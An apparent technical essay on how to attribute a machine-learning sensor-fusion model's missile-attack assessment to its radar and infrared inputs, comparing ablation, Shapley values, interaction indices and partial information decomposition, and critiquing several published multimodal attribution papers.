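# Attributing a Fused Decision to Its Contributing Sensors

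## Two-sensor confirmation and the fused attack assessment

Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of instrument into one picture or decision. Increasingly, a machine-learning model does this, for example by computing a single output from radar returns and infrared images. Each kind of input is called a modality, and the output is called a fused assessment. The assessment does not show how much each modality influenced it, so modality attribution methods try to estimate this afterwards.

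Attribution methods come from general machine learning research, most of it unrelated to weapons. Missile warning is a demanding case for them because the United States has long required two different types of sensor to indicate an attack. If a model merges the two sensors' data, the crew needs a way to check whether both sensors indicated an attack.

### How satellites and radars detect a missile

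A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor for the first few minutes of flight and coasts for the rest. While the motor burns, the exhaust is hot enough for a satellite to detect its infrared radiation from tens of thousands of kilometres away. According to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), six American satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, monitor for these launch signatures from geostationary orbit, where each stays over one spot on the earth. Because they view the earth from above, they can detect a launch very early. The strong signal ends when the motor cuts off and the plume disappears.

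Radar detects the object itself by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. A series of echoes gives the object's position, speed and predicted path. The pulses cannot pass through the earth, so radar detects a missile from another continent only after it has climbed above the radar's horizon. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. The instruction lists warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, among other places.

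According to the 2019 edition of *JP 3-72*, the US military's joint doctrine for nuclear operations, space-based sensors usually give the first indication of a launch, and ground radars then add information and confirm the attack. Infrared data from the satellites may be the only evidence for some minutes. If a radar has detected nothing at that stage, it has not contradicted the satellite, because the missile may still be below the radar's horizon.

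### Dual phenomenology

Both kinds of sensor produce false alarms. The Strategic Command instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference among the background noise from which a warning system must pick out a real launch. It says operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but "can never" get it to zero.

A sensor's phenomenology is the physical effect it responds to, and the safeguard called dual phenomenology requires two sensor types that respond to different effects to confirm an attack warning. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* explains that this requirement lets operators screen out alarms that arise only in the satellites or only in the radars. Sunlight glancing off high cloud, or a fire at a gas plant, can resemble a rocket motor in infrared, but neither puts an object on a ballistic path for a radar to find. If a radar mistakes a satellite for a warhead, there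 will be no matching hot plume a few minutes earlier. If each sensor gave a convincing false picture of an attack on one day in a thousand, and the errors were unrelated, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days.

The protection comes from combining sensors that detect different physical effects, and a second sensor of the same kind gives much less of it. The Strategic Command instruction also calls for "stereo" coverage in some regions, meaning two infrared satellites that view the same area from different angles. Hayes points out that this helps to locate and characterise a missile in three dimensions, but both satellites would still detect the heat of a gas fire. The two sensors need not be infrared and radar. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes the principle as using two independent sources that rely on different physical effects, and gives the example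 of infrared sensors paired with nuclear detonation sensors. The Strategic Command instruction pairs infrared with radar and rates warning coverage by how much of the threat area each covers, with green at 75 percent or more and red below 25 percent.

The second confirmation takes time, and commanders do not always wait for it. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in a theatre of war, whose flight times are very short, the same instruction puts speed first and allows more false reports. For an attack on North America, where a false report could contribute to a decision to launch nuclear weapons, it requires warning that is accurate and unambiguous as well as timely.

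### From two reports to one score

Suppose one process turns infrared data into a report and a separate process turns radar data into another. Each report is a per-sensor verdict, an assessment computed from only one sensor's data. The crew can count the verdicts and see whether they agree.

A learned fusion model replaces the separate infrared and radar reports with a single assessment. Engineers train it on many examples of both data streams paired with the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Unless the engineers design for it, nothing in this procedure keeps the infrared and radar information separate inside the model. The crew sees one line on a screen, such as "attack, 98 percent." They cannot tell from that figure whether the model received two strong signals, a strong infrared signal and an empty radar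 record, or two weak signals that mattered only in combination.

There are still good engineering reasons to build such a model. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese writing on missile warning, note that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, speeds up detection and maintains performance when one sensor fails. But this robustness to sensor failure is also part of why the score is hard to interpret. A model that performs well without radar data will return a high score even when that data is missing, so the displayed score may barely change.

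Richter and Tom argue that operators cannot apply dual phenomenology unless they can identify which sensor a detection came from, and that fused verdicts can erode this ability. They do not claim that fusion rules out the safeguard, and they would count separate assessments for each modality as a sign that it survives. Their evidence about China comes from open publications, which show research interests better than operating practice. Their point about tracing detections doesn't depend on that evidence, because it follows from what a fused score is. They also worry that operators under the pressure of an incoming strike may simply go with a confident fused verdict.

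*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a 2026 solicitation from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, addresses part of the problem by calling for transparent reasoning and data provenance alongside confidence scores. Provenance is a record of where data came from. It would show that radar data went into the model, but not whether that data made any difference to the result.

In principle, a crew could set the score aside and go back to the raw data. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a fictional warning operator who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alarm, and who can no longer get at the raw data because of new machine-learning tools. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* claims, without supporting data, that staff will hardly be able to check a machine's decision in the time available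 and can only believe it. Agahi (2026) observes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that people still interpret the output of semi-automated equipment in current American systems. Still, if two minutes is roughly right, attribution is attractive because a crew would have time to read one or two extra numbers and not much else.

### Ablation, substitute inputs and log-odds

Ablation is the most direct way to find out whether an input mattered: remove the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. To estimate what radar contributed to the 98 percent, an analyst would rerun the model on the same event without the radar data and see how far the score fell.

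Most models cannot run without a radar input, so the analyst has to replace the missing data with a substitute, which might be a block of zeros, the average of many radar records, or a real record from another night. One model may treat a block of zeros as a radar that is switched off, while another may treat it as a working radar that has searched the sky and found nothing. A switched-off radar provides no evidence either way, but a working radar that finds nothing where and when an attack should be visible is evidence against one. Substitutes that represent these two situations can therefore produce different scores, and so different estimates of what the real radar data contributed.

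The analyst also needs a scale on which to measure the fall. Probabilities are a poor one because they bunch up near 100 percent. Raising the odds of an attack tenfold takes an even chance to 91 percent, a jump of 41 points. The same tenfold rise takes 98 percent to 99.8, which looks like almost nothing. Many attribution methods therefore work in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

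log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability and ln is the natural logarithm. In log-odds, 50 percent becomes 0, 98 percent about +3.9, and 2 percent about −3.9. A tenfold change in the odds moves the log-odds by about 2.3, whatever the starting odds.

Researchers can apply ablation to a whole test set or to a single decision. For a test set, which consists of examples with known answers kept out of training, they remove radar from every case and report the loss in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent over ten thousand cases, the model makes some use of radar in general. But the whole loss may come from a few hundred cases in which the infrared view was poor, while radar changed nothing in the others. A crew assessing one event needs a score for that decision. That score describes how the model handled the event but does not indicate how often the model is right.

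### What "both sensors supported it" can mean

Someone who asks whether both sensors supported the assessment could have any of these questions in mind:

- Dependence: would the output have been different without each sensor's data?
- Single-sensor sufficiency: would each sensor's data, without the other's, have led to the same verdict?
- Independence of errors: if one sensor was wrong, was the other any more likely to be wrong as well?

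Attribution measures dependence, but people can easily read its results as a measure of sufficiency, and they will sometimes be badly wrong. The invented cases below all end in the same fused score; log-odds are in parentheses.

| Case | Both sensors | Infrared alone | Radar alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor clearly shows an attack | 98% (+3.9) | 97% (+3.5) | 96% (+3.2) |
| Only infrared shows an attack | 98% (+3.9) | 98% (+3.9) | 1% (−4.6) |
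| Only the combination looks like an attack | 98% (+3.9) | 10% (−2.2) | 10% (−2.2) |

Removing radar lowers the log-odds of an attack by 0.4 when both sensors clearly show one, and does not lower them when only infrared does. A display of contributions would therefore put radar at or near zero in both events, although the radar data alone would have justified the alarm in the first event but not the second. Radar's contribution is small in the first event because the sensors are largely redundant, so infrared still supplies much of the same information about whether there was an attack.

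The opposite error occurs when only the combination of the two sensors looks like an attack. Neither sensor on its own would have led the model to report an attack, but removing either one lowers the log-odds by 6.1, so the display would show two large contributions. A crew could reasonably mistake these for strong double confirmation. The combined pattern may be good evidence, and models that pick up such patterns can outperform those that don't, but it doesn't meet the dual phenomenology requirement that each source confirm the attack.

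Attribution can be designed to show whether either sensor's data would be sufficient alone. With only two sensors, ablating one leaves the other, so the runs used to calculate each sensor's contribution also produce the two single-sensor scores. Designers could show the crew those scores instead of the contributions. The scores would be useful only if the model behaves sensibly when a sensor is missing, which depends on its training and on the substitute input. Alternatively, designers could keep a true per-sensor assessment, using a separate model that never receives the other sensor's data.

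Neither kind of score can show whether the sensors' errors are independent. Every ablation starts from the data that arrived. If both streams are wrong in the same way, the model may depend on both, and each may be sufficient for an attack assessment, even when there is no attack. Barrett gives two ways this can happen. A fault can arise outside the sensors, as when a bad computer chip generated false missile reports at the North American warning command in 1980. Or a real event can resemble an attack in both satellite and radar data, as a long-range missile with a conventional warhead might. To judge independence, engineers would have to trace which power supplies, data links and computers the two sensor chains share, and study how often the sensors' false alarms have coincided.

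Fusion also gives the sensors a shared component. Even if two sensors have no hardware in common, one model processes the data from both, and a flaw in that model, perhaps from unrepresentative training examples, can distort how it interprets both. Rerunning the model with one sensor removed does not avoid the flaw, because the model is the same. Richter and Tom describe the alternative to a fused verdict as agreement between physically distinct systems with "independent assessment chains", which include the processing as well as the sensors. Separate models for radar and infrared come closer to that, though less so if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks.

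## Theory: what it means for a sensor to contribute

A model that fuses radar and infrared data can score the same event four times: with real data from both sensors, from radar only, from infrared only, and from neither. Several standard formulas for a sensor's contribution are simple arithmetic on these four scores. The formulas can give very different results for the same event, because a sensor's effect often depends on whether the model has the other sensor's data.

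### Three formulas from four scores

Write s(both), s(radar), s(infrared) and s(neither) for the log-odds of an attack in the four runs. The leave-one-out effect of a sensor is the full output minus the output without that sensor:

leave-one-out effect of radar = s(both) − s(infrared)

leave-one-out effect of infrared = s(both) − s(radar)

The radar formula adds radar last, to a model that already has the infrared data. An analyst could also add radar first and measure s(radar) − s(neither). If the infrared data is enough to determine the decision, adding radar first may change the score a lot, while adding it last may not change it at all.

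The Shapley value avoids the choice by averaging over both orders. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who can form teams. Here the sensors are the players and the score is the payout:

Shapley value of radar = ½ [s(radar) − s(neither)] + ½ [s(both) − s(infrared)]

For infrared, swap the two names. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, give the general form for p modalities:

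Shapley value of j = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ s(S and j) − s(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of modalities that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of modalities in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three sensors, it is 1/3 when j comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where only one other sensor comes before j, and 1/3 when j comes last. The number of runs doubles with each extra sensor, from four for two sensors to eight for three and sixteen for four.

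There is a strong mathematical argument for this particular average. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, list four properties that a fair division should have:

- Efficiency: the values add up to s(both) − s(neither).
- Symmetry: two sensors that make the same difference in every combination receive the same value.
- Dummy: a sensor that always adds the same amount, whatever else is present, receives that amount.
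- Additivity: if an analyst adds two models' scores together, each sensor's values add in the same way.

The Shapley value is the only method with all four properties. Hu and colleagues apply it to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, and the same algebra works for the log-odds of a single event.

Averaging has a cost, because the result no longer shows how much of the score came from the two sensors jointly. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep the joint part separate. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use their index to explain models that classify an image together with a text. With radar and infrared in place of image and text, it consists of three terms:

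radar effect = s(radar) − s(neither)

infrared effect = s(infrared) − s(neither)

interaction = s(both) − s(radar) − s(infrared) + s(neither)

The three terms always add up to s(both) − s(neither). The interaction is positive when the two sensors together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they raise it by less.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that has versions of the Shapley properties plus one more, which determines how joint effects are assigned. If a score rises only when both sensors are present, the whole rise must be assigned to their interaction, not to either sensor's own effect. For two sensors, the older Shapley interaction index counts the interaction twice, once within the Shapley values and again as a separate term, so its terms don't add up to the total change in score. The newer index is still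 limited when it is used with three or more sensors but has terms only for pairs, because the pair terms then include any three-way effect.

A sensor's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction, and its leave-one-out effect is its own effect plus all of the interaction, so the two agree only when the interaction is zero. Hu and colleagues overlook this when they state that the Perceptual Score, an earlier leave-one-out measure based on accuracy, measures the same contribution as theirs when there are just two modalities. Under their own two-modality formula, the two measures can differ.

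### Four events with the same fused score

The events in this table are invented. In each one, the fused score is +4 (a 98 percent probability of attack), and the model returns −4 (about 2 percent) without data from either sensor. Each pair of numbers gives radar first and infrared second.

| Event | Score from one sensor alone | Leave-one-out effects | Shapley values | Separate effects | Interaction |
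|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +4 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | −8 |
| B | −3, −3 | 7, 7 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | +6 |
| C | +4, −4 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 0 |
| D | +6, −6 | 10, −2 | 10, −2 | 10, −2 | 0 |

In B, for example, adding radar first raises the score from −4 to −3, a gain of 1. Adding it last raises the score from −3 to +4, a gain of 7. Radar's Shapley value is the average of 1 and 7, which is 4. The interaction is 4 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 6.

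In A, a satellite might have detected a hot plume while a radar tracked an object on a matching path. In B, the sensors might have picked up a faint heat source and a broken radar track, neither of which would raise an alarm by itself. C has a clear radar track, but its infrared data gives the same score as having no data. In D, the radar signal is even stronger, but the infrared data lowers the log-odds from −4 to −6. This could happen if an infrared satellite had a clear view of the launch area and detected no plume. D therefore resembles the false alarm in which a radar mistakes a satellite for a warhead.

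### Why an even split tells a crew so little

The Shapley values are 4 and 4 in both A and B. A display that converted them to shares would show 50/50 for both events, even though either sensor could establish one of the events by itself and neither could establish the other alone. Better estimation would not change this. In both events the two sensors score equally when alone, so any method with the symmetry property must give them equal values. Any method with the efficiency property must make those values total 8, so a method with both properties must give each sensor 4.

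The difference between the two Shapley values is s(radar) − s(infrared), and their sum is s(both) − s(neither). The values therefore depend on the gap between the two single-sensor scores, not on how high the scores are. If s(both) and s(neither) stay the same, single-sensor scores of +4 and +4, 0 and 0, or −3 and −3 all produce the same pair of Shapley values.

Leave-one-out effects separate A from B, but they rank the two events in the wrong order for a crew that wants confirmation. Both sensors get 0 in A, the best-confirmed event of the four, and 7 in B. Someone who read "radar: 0, infrared: 0" next to a 98 percent attack score would probably suspect a display fault.

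The zeros in A partly reflect how the model combines evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If the sensors' errors were unrelated, both in real attacks and on quiet nights, the rule would add the two sensors' evidence in log-odds. Each sensor alone raises the log-odds by 8 in A, so the fused score should be −4 + 8 + 8 = +12, and removing either sensor should lower it by 8. The model's score is only +4. The model may have learned to discount the second sensor as a repetition of the first, or its output may be unable to exceed +4. The interaction of −8 measures the shortfall, but we can't tell from it which explanation is right, and neither explanation implies that the radar evidence was weak.

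### What absolute shares hide

Percentages are a natural choice for a display, but contributions can be negative. Hasić and colleagues get round this by taking the size of each term without its sign:

share of a term = |term| / ( |radar effect| + |infrared effect| + |interaction| )

For D this gives radar 83 percent, infrared 17 percent and interaction zero. The infrared data was evidence against an attack, but a reader would naturally take the 17 percent as modest support. In another invented event with the same fused and "neither" scores, radar alone scores about +2.7 and infrared alone about −2.7. Each sensor raises the log-odds above −4, so both support the verdict to some degree, but the shares are again 83 and 17 percent.

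Hasić and colleagues warn that absolute values hide signs and cancellation, and they keep the signed terms for their own analysis. In their opening example, a classifier diagnoses a collapsed lung from a chest image although the written report rules it out. The shares are 86.8 percent for the image, 12 percent for the text and 1.2 percent for the interaction. A reader can't tell from the 12 percent whether the text raised or lowered the score for a collapsed lung.

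Shares also discard the size of the effects. If a radar fails so completely that its data is identical to the substitute input, the radar effect and the interaction are both zero by construction, and infrared receives 100 percent whether it raised the log-odds by 8 or by 0.1. Hasić and colleagues make the same point about their own corruption tests, in which the intact modality receives the entire share.

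### Confirmation as single-sensor sufficiency

Dual phenomenology calls for single-sensor sufficiency, which an analyst can test directly with two of the four scores. If t is the score at which the crew would report an attack, both single-sensor scores must reach it:

min [ s(radar), s(infrared) ] ≥ t

With t at +3, or 95 percent, only A passes. Its lower single-sensor score is +4, compared with −3 in B, −4 in C and −6 in D. Confirmation depends on how each sensor compares with the threshold, so shares are the wrong measure for it because they compare the sensors with each other.

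An analyst can recover the single-sensor scores from leave-one-out effects if the display also shows the fused score. Subtracting *radar's* effect from the fused score gives the score from *infrared* alone, and vice versa. If both effects are zero and the fused score is +4, each sensor alone scores +4, which is full confirmation. The analyst can also recover the single-sensor scores from the Shapley-Taylor terms if s(neither) is known. Shapley values do not allow this recovery, even when the analyst has all the totals.

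One objection is that the test is too strict. Suppose that each sensor alone moves the log-odds from −4 to 0, an even chance, and that their evidence adds up to a fused score of +4. Each sensor has multiplied the odds of an attack by about 55, so both seem to have supported the assessment, yet neither passes at a threshold of +3. A weaker rule could require only that each sensor's separate effect be positive and reasonably large. It would accept this event, still reject C and D, and also reject B if the minimum were above 1. But the stricter test fits dual phenomenology better, because the weaker rule would also accept verdicts that neither sensor could justify alone, and a large relative rise from a very low starting point can still leave an attack unlikely.

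A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Suppose engineers trained a model to report an attack only when both sensors showed one, which is a sensible way to build dual phenomenology into it. Even if both signals were perfect, the model would return a low score when an analyst replaced one of them with an empty record. The four scores would look like those of B even though the event was like A. Low single-sensor scores from a fused model can therefore mean either that the data was weak or that the model requires both sensors. A separate model for each sensor would avoid this ambiguity.

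### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The interaction term is negative when the sensors mostly duplicate each other and positive when they mostly complement each other. Sensors can do both at once, and the term gives only the net effect. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to measure the two effects separately.

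Their method uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. They divide the information that two sources provide about an outcome into four parts. Each source may have unique information that the other lacks. The two may share redundant information, which either could supply. They may also have synergistic information, which is available only from the combination. With I for mutual information and Y for the outcome, *Multivariate information measures* (2011) sets out how the parts fit together:

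I(radar, infrared; Y) = unique(radar) + unique(infrared) + redundant + synergistic

I(radar; Y) = unique(radar) + redundant

I(infrared; Y) = unique(infrared) + redundant

Three toy rules illustrate the parts. Each has two inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the identical-input rule, the inputs always match and the output copies them. In the other two rules, the inputs are independent. Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when the inputs differ, and AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The amounts are in bits.

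| Rule | From one input | From both | Unique to each | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

With identical inputs, either one reveals the output and the other adds nothing. Under XOR, one input alone leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two together determine it. AND mixes the two kinds of information. Its output is 1 a quarter of the time, so the initial uncertainty is 0.81 bits. An input of 0 makes the output 0, and an input of 1 leaves it equally likely to be 0 or 1, so one input removes 0.31 bits on average. The other input would do the same, so that part is redundant. The remaining 0.50 bits require both inputs.

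If an analyst uses mutual information in place of the four log-odds scores, the interaction becomes synergistic minus redundant information. It is −1 for identical inputs, +1 for XOR and +0.19 for AND. The figure for AND is small because sizeable amounts of both kinds partly cancel, and *Multivariate information measures* makes the same point about an older measure called interaction information. On this scale, a sensor's Shapley value is its unique information plus half of the redundant and half of the synergistic information. This is half a bit per input both for identical inputs and for XOR, the same problem that arose with A and B.

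The decomposition is less useful as a guide to confirmation because researchers disagree on how to calculate it. It has four unknown parts but only three equations, so they have to define one part separately. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) reports no consensus on how to do this, and *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that the generally accepted axioms do not single out one measure. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each possible outcome, the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide about it, then averaging over the outcomes.

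A popular alternative by Bertschinger and colleagues starts with unique information. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* describes the idea with a person, Alice, who has access to one source and must be able to prove that it contains something the other source lacks. The formal version considers every joint distribution q that preserves how each source by itself relates to the outcome. It then takes the smallest amount that radar could add for someone who already has the infrared data:

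unique(radar) = minimum over q of I_q(radar; Y | infrared)

The two definitions agree for all three toy rules, although they can differ elsewhere.

### A score built on unique information alone

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, use the Bertschinger definition to score how much text and images contribute inside a fused model. They apply it to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input internally. A modality's contribution is its portion of the total unique information:

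contribution of modality 1 = U₁ / (U₁ + U₂)

U₁ and U₂ are the unique information of the two modalities. The formula leaves out redundant information. If two sensors agree fully and each could supply the whole answer, both unique terms are zero and the score is 0/0, so it is undefined in the situation a crew hopes to find.

The score is also 0/0 for XOR and for AND. By Amit and colleagues' own definition, the AND rule has no unique information, although they describe it as having some because a 0 on either input determines the output. The two inputs relate to the output in the same way, so one of the permitted distributions makes them identical. In that distribution, one input adds nothing to the other, so the minimum is zero.

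Their validation test has the same problem. They generated two independent, normally distributed inputs and combined them by rules chosen in advance. When the output was the sum or product of the inputs, each input scored about 50 percent, which they count as a success. But both rules are symmetric, so the exact unique information is zero for each input. The 50 percent figures must come from the estimation procedure, which groups the continuous values into clusters and works from a finite sample.

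Real data would rarely produce an exact 0/0, because estimation errors leave small nonzero values. The resulting percentages can mislead, which is arguably worse than being undefined. Suppose two sensors share 0.9 bits of information, and their unique information is estimated at 0.001 and 0.003 bits. The display would show 25 percent and 75 percent, which looks like a clear imbalance even though the sensors agree almost completely.

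The published measurements are too inconsistent to offset these problems. For LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, the 2025 preprint reports that text contributes 57.9 percent on the GQA benchmark. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) later published a revised paper under the same title, and *VLMs Are Mostly Reading, Not Looking*, a blog post about the work, gives the corresponding figure as 71.7 percent. The blog post's scores for the CLEVR benchmark are also nearly identical to the preprint's scores for a different benchmark, NLVR2.

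### One event or a population of events

Partial information decomposition describes patterns across many events, but a crew has to assess a single one. Williams and Beer emphasise that mutual information is an average over outcomes. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, accordingly call redundancy, uniqueness and synergy statistics "of a multimodal distribution". Researchers mostly use the method at that scale. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* profiles models across benchmarks, and finds high synergy on reasoning tasks and more reliance on language alone on tasks that need expert knowledge. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, similarly try to establish whether such models succeed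 through vision, language or a true combination of the two. Such a profile could show engineers that a warning model relies mainly on infrared, but a crew could not use it to check an individual alarm.

Amit and colleagues nevertheless claim "per-sample contributions" and print a table of them for individual images, although in their abstract they promise only figures for layers and datasets. Their procedure estimates probabilities by sorting many embeddings into clusters and counting how often the clusters occur together. A single case has only one combination of text cluster, image cluster and output, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. Every part of the decomposition is therefore zero, and the score is again 0/0. A per-sample score would have to be computed over some other set of observations, which the method section does not define.

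The printed examples don't resolve the matter. In one, the question is whether a utensil on a table looks clean and black. The paper's table lists unique information of 0.399 for text and 0.946 for the image, from which the formula yields a text contribution of about 30 percent, but the table lists 52 percent. That column is labeled a confidence score, so the figure may be a different quantity, but the paper's algorithm uses the same symbol for the contribution.

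A proper decomposition of single events is possible in principle, though it requires a different construction. For one event, the information that a reading provides about an attack is

log₂ [ p(attack, given the reading) / p(attack) ]

and this can be negative. In D the infrared data lowers the probability from 1.8 percent to about 0.25 percent, which is −2.9 bits. The usual decomposition cannot handle negative amounts. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, split each amount into two non-negative components and decompose those separately. The specificity is how surprising the reading is overall, and the ambiguity is how surprising it would be if the outcome were already known. The information is the first minus the second.

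Even this would require reliable probabilities for the readings, and radar and infrared streams are far more complicated than a pair of binary inputs. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* describes existing estimators as computationally demanding and inaccurate for continuous data with many dimensions. There are also no recorded nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate these probabilities, so engineers working on missile warning systems would have to rely on simulations.

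Chandy and colleagues use a different score to link single cases to populations. It measures how much a set of modalities reduces the prediction error for one case, compared with a predictor that uses none of them. If the predictors are ideal and the error measure is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, the average score over all cases equals mutual information. Calculating the score for a particular case requires knowing the right answer, so Chandy and colleagues use past cases with known answers to predict a range for a new case's Shapley values. They caution that estimates can vary considerably when modalities are correlated or redundant, as two sensors observing the same missile would be. The four log-odds scores can be computed while an alarm is still in progress, because they don't require the right answer, only the event's own data and substitutes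 for whatever the analyst removes.

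## Experiments that remove a modality across a whole test set

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published three influential versions of ablation across a whole test set, mostly using models that answer questions about images or classify social media posts. The versions differ in what replaces the missing modality and in how they treat interaction between modalities.

### Swapping a modality between test cases

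Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, remove a modality by shuffling it. To measure reliance on images, they give the model each question with an image from another, randomly chosen test case and check whether it still answers correctly. They repeat this with five random images per question and average the results:

image score = accuracy with the right images − accuracy with swapped images

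The score is a leave-one-out effect, measured in accuracy. A more accurate model can lose more accuracy, so Gat and colleagues also report the score as a share of the model's accuracy. A second version divides the score by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, the model LXMERT answered 69.0 percent correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.5 percent with swapped images and 27.4 percent with swapped questions. On yes/no questions, it kept three quarters of its accuracy with swapped images, falling from 85.3 to 64.6 percent.

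Gat and colleagues concluded that newer, more accurate models relied less on the image than older ones. The evidence is clearest on VQA-CP, a dataset rearranged so that the common answers differ between training and test questions and memorising them doesn't help.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Points lost with swapped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | LMH | 52.2 | 25.1 |
| VQA-CP | RMFE | 54.2 | 24.3 |
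| VQA-CP | CSS | 57.9 | 21.4 |
| VQAv2 | LMH | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| VQAv2 | BUTD | 63.1 | 28.7 |
| VQAv2 | BAN | 65.7 | 30.6 |
| VQAv2 | LXMERT | 69.0 | 32.5 |

On VQAv2 the trend is reversed, and the most accurate model loses the most. Most of their results for conversations about images also show the newer models relying more on the image. The "surprisingly consistent trend" in their abstract therefore rests largely on one dataset.

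Gat and colleagues' investigation of CSS is more convincing. On yes/no questions in VQA-CP, swapping the images lowered CSS's accuracy by only 0.6 points. CSS creates extra training examples by masking parts of images or questions and changing the answers, which incidentally balances the yes and no answers. In the original training data, the answer to questions beginning with "has" was always no, while in the test data it was usually yes. When they trained the older LMH model with the rebalanced answers, leaving every image and question unchanged, its accuracy rose to 57.5 percent. So almost all of CSS's advantage came from rebalancing the answers.

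The method exposed another shortcut in SocialIQ, a test in which a model is given a video and judges whether an answer about the people in it is true. Swapping the videos lowered the baseline model's score by about one point. True answers tended to use positive words, and an off-the-shelf program that rates the sentiment of text scored 66.7 percent without any training on the task, compared with 64.8 percent for the baseline model, which had the video.

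Gat and colleagues ran an experiment closer to sensor fusion, using a model that counts people in crowds from images and sound. They found that the model relied more on sound when the images were poor. With good images, swapping the sound lowered their accuracy measure by 3.8 points. With poor images, they report a loss of 9.9 points, but the accuracies they list, 72.5 and 66.6, differ by only 5.9. Both figures are larger than 3.8, so the finding holds, but the size of the loss with poor images is uncertain.

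### Replacing a model with a sum of single-modality scores

A model can lose accuracy under both kinds of swap without combining the modalities in any interesting way, because it may simply add a hint from the text to a hint from the image. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test for this with a method called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). It finds the closest approximation to a trained model's scores that has this form:

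score = (a number that depends only on the text) + (a number that depends only on the image)

To approximate the model's scores without interactions between text and image, an analyst runs the model on every text paired with every image. The approximate score for a case is the average score for its text across all images, plus the average score for its image across all texts, minus the overall average. If the approximate scores give the right answers as often as the original ones, interactions weren't improving the model's accuracy. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of cases, so Hessel and Lee suggest random samples of about 500 cases for large datasets, which still requires 250,000 runs per sample.

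They first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy when a task requires interaction between modalities. On artificial data designed to require it, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 53.8 percent, close to guessing. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on VQAv2 and from 60.3 to 41.0 percent on GQA, another set of questions about images.

They then applied EMAP to seven tasks not designed to require interaction, such as judging the intent of Instagram posts, the sentiment of tweets and the popularity of Reddit posts. In six of the seven, the EMAP version scored essentially the same as the original model. In one of the sentiment tasks, a model capable of interactions scored 80.9 percent and its EMAP version scored 80.7 percent, so the model's lead over a simple additive model, which scored 76.1 percent, was not good evidence that interactions helped. The exception was a task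 about how images and text relate in tweets, where the EMAP version scored 2.4 points lower on a 100-point scale.

It would be easy to read too much into a result like this for a warning model. Suppose a test set contains one attack and one quiet night, and the model gives these log-odds of an attack:

| | Infrared from the attack | Infrared from the quiet night |
|---|---|---|
| Radar from the attack | +4 | −4 |
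| Radar from the quiet night | −4 | −4 |

The model reports an attack only if both sensors show one. For the real attack, the radar average is 0, the infrared average is 0 and the overall average is −2, so the EMAP score is 0 + 0 + 2 = +2. This is half the original score but still above zero, so the verdict is still "attack" and accuracy doesn't change. Hessel and Lee point out that an additive score with a cutoff can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no rules for one binary feature from each modality, including AND. It fails only on exclusive-or and its reverse. Engineers therefore can't determine from unchanged accuracy under EMAP whether one sensor would have been enough.

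### Shapley values of accuracy

Hu and colleagues' method, SHAPE, uses accuracy instead of log-odds in the Shapley formula. When one modality is missing, they feed the model zeros in its place. When both are missing, the model would give the same arbitrary answer every time, so instead of running it they use the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. SHAPE also includes a cooperation score, which is the interaction term from the theory section applied to accuracy.

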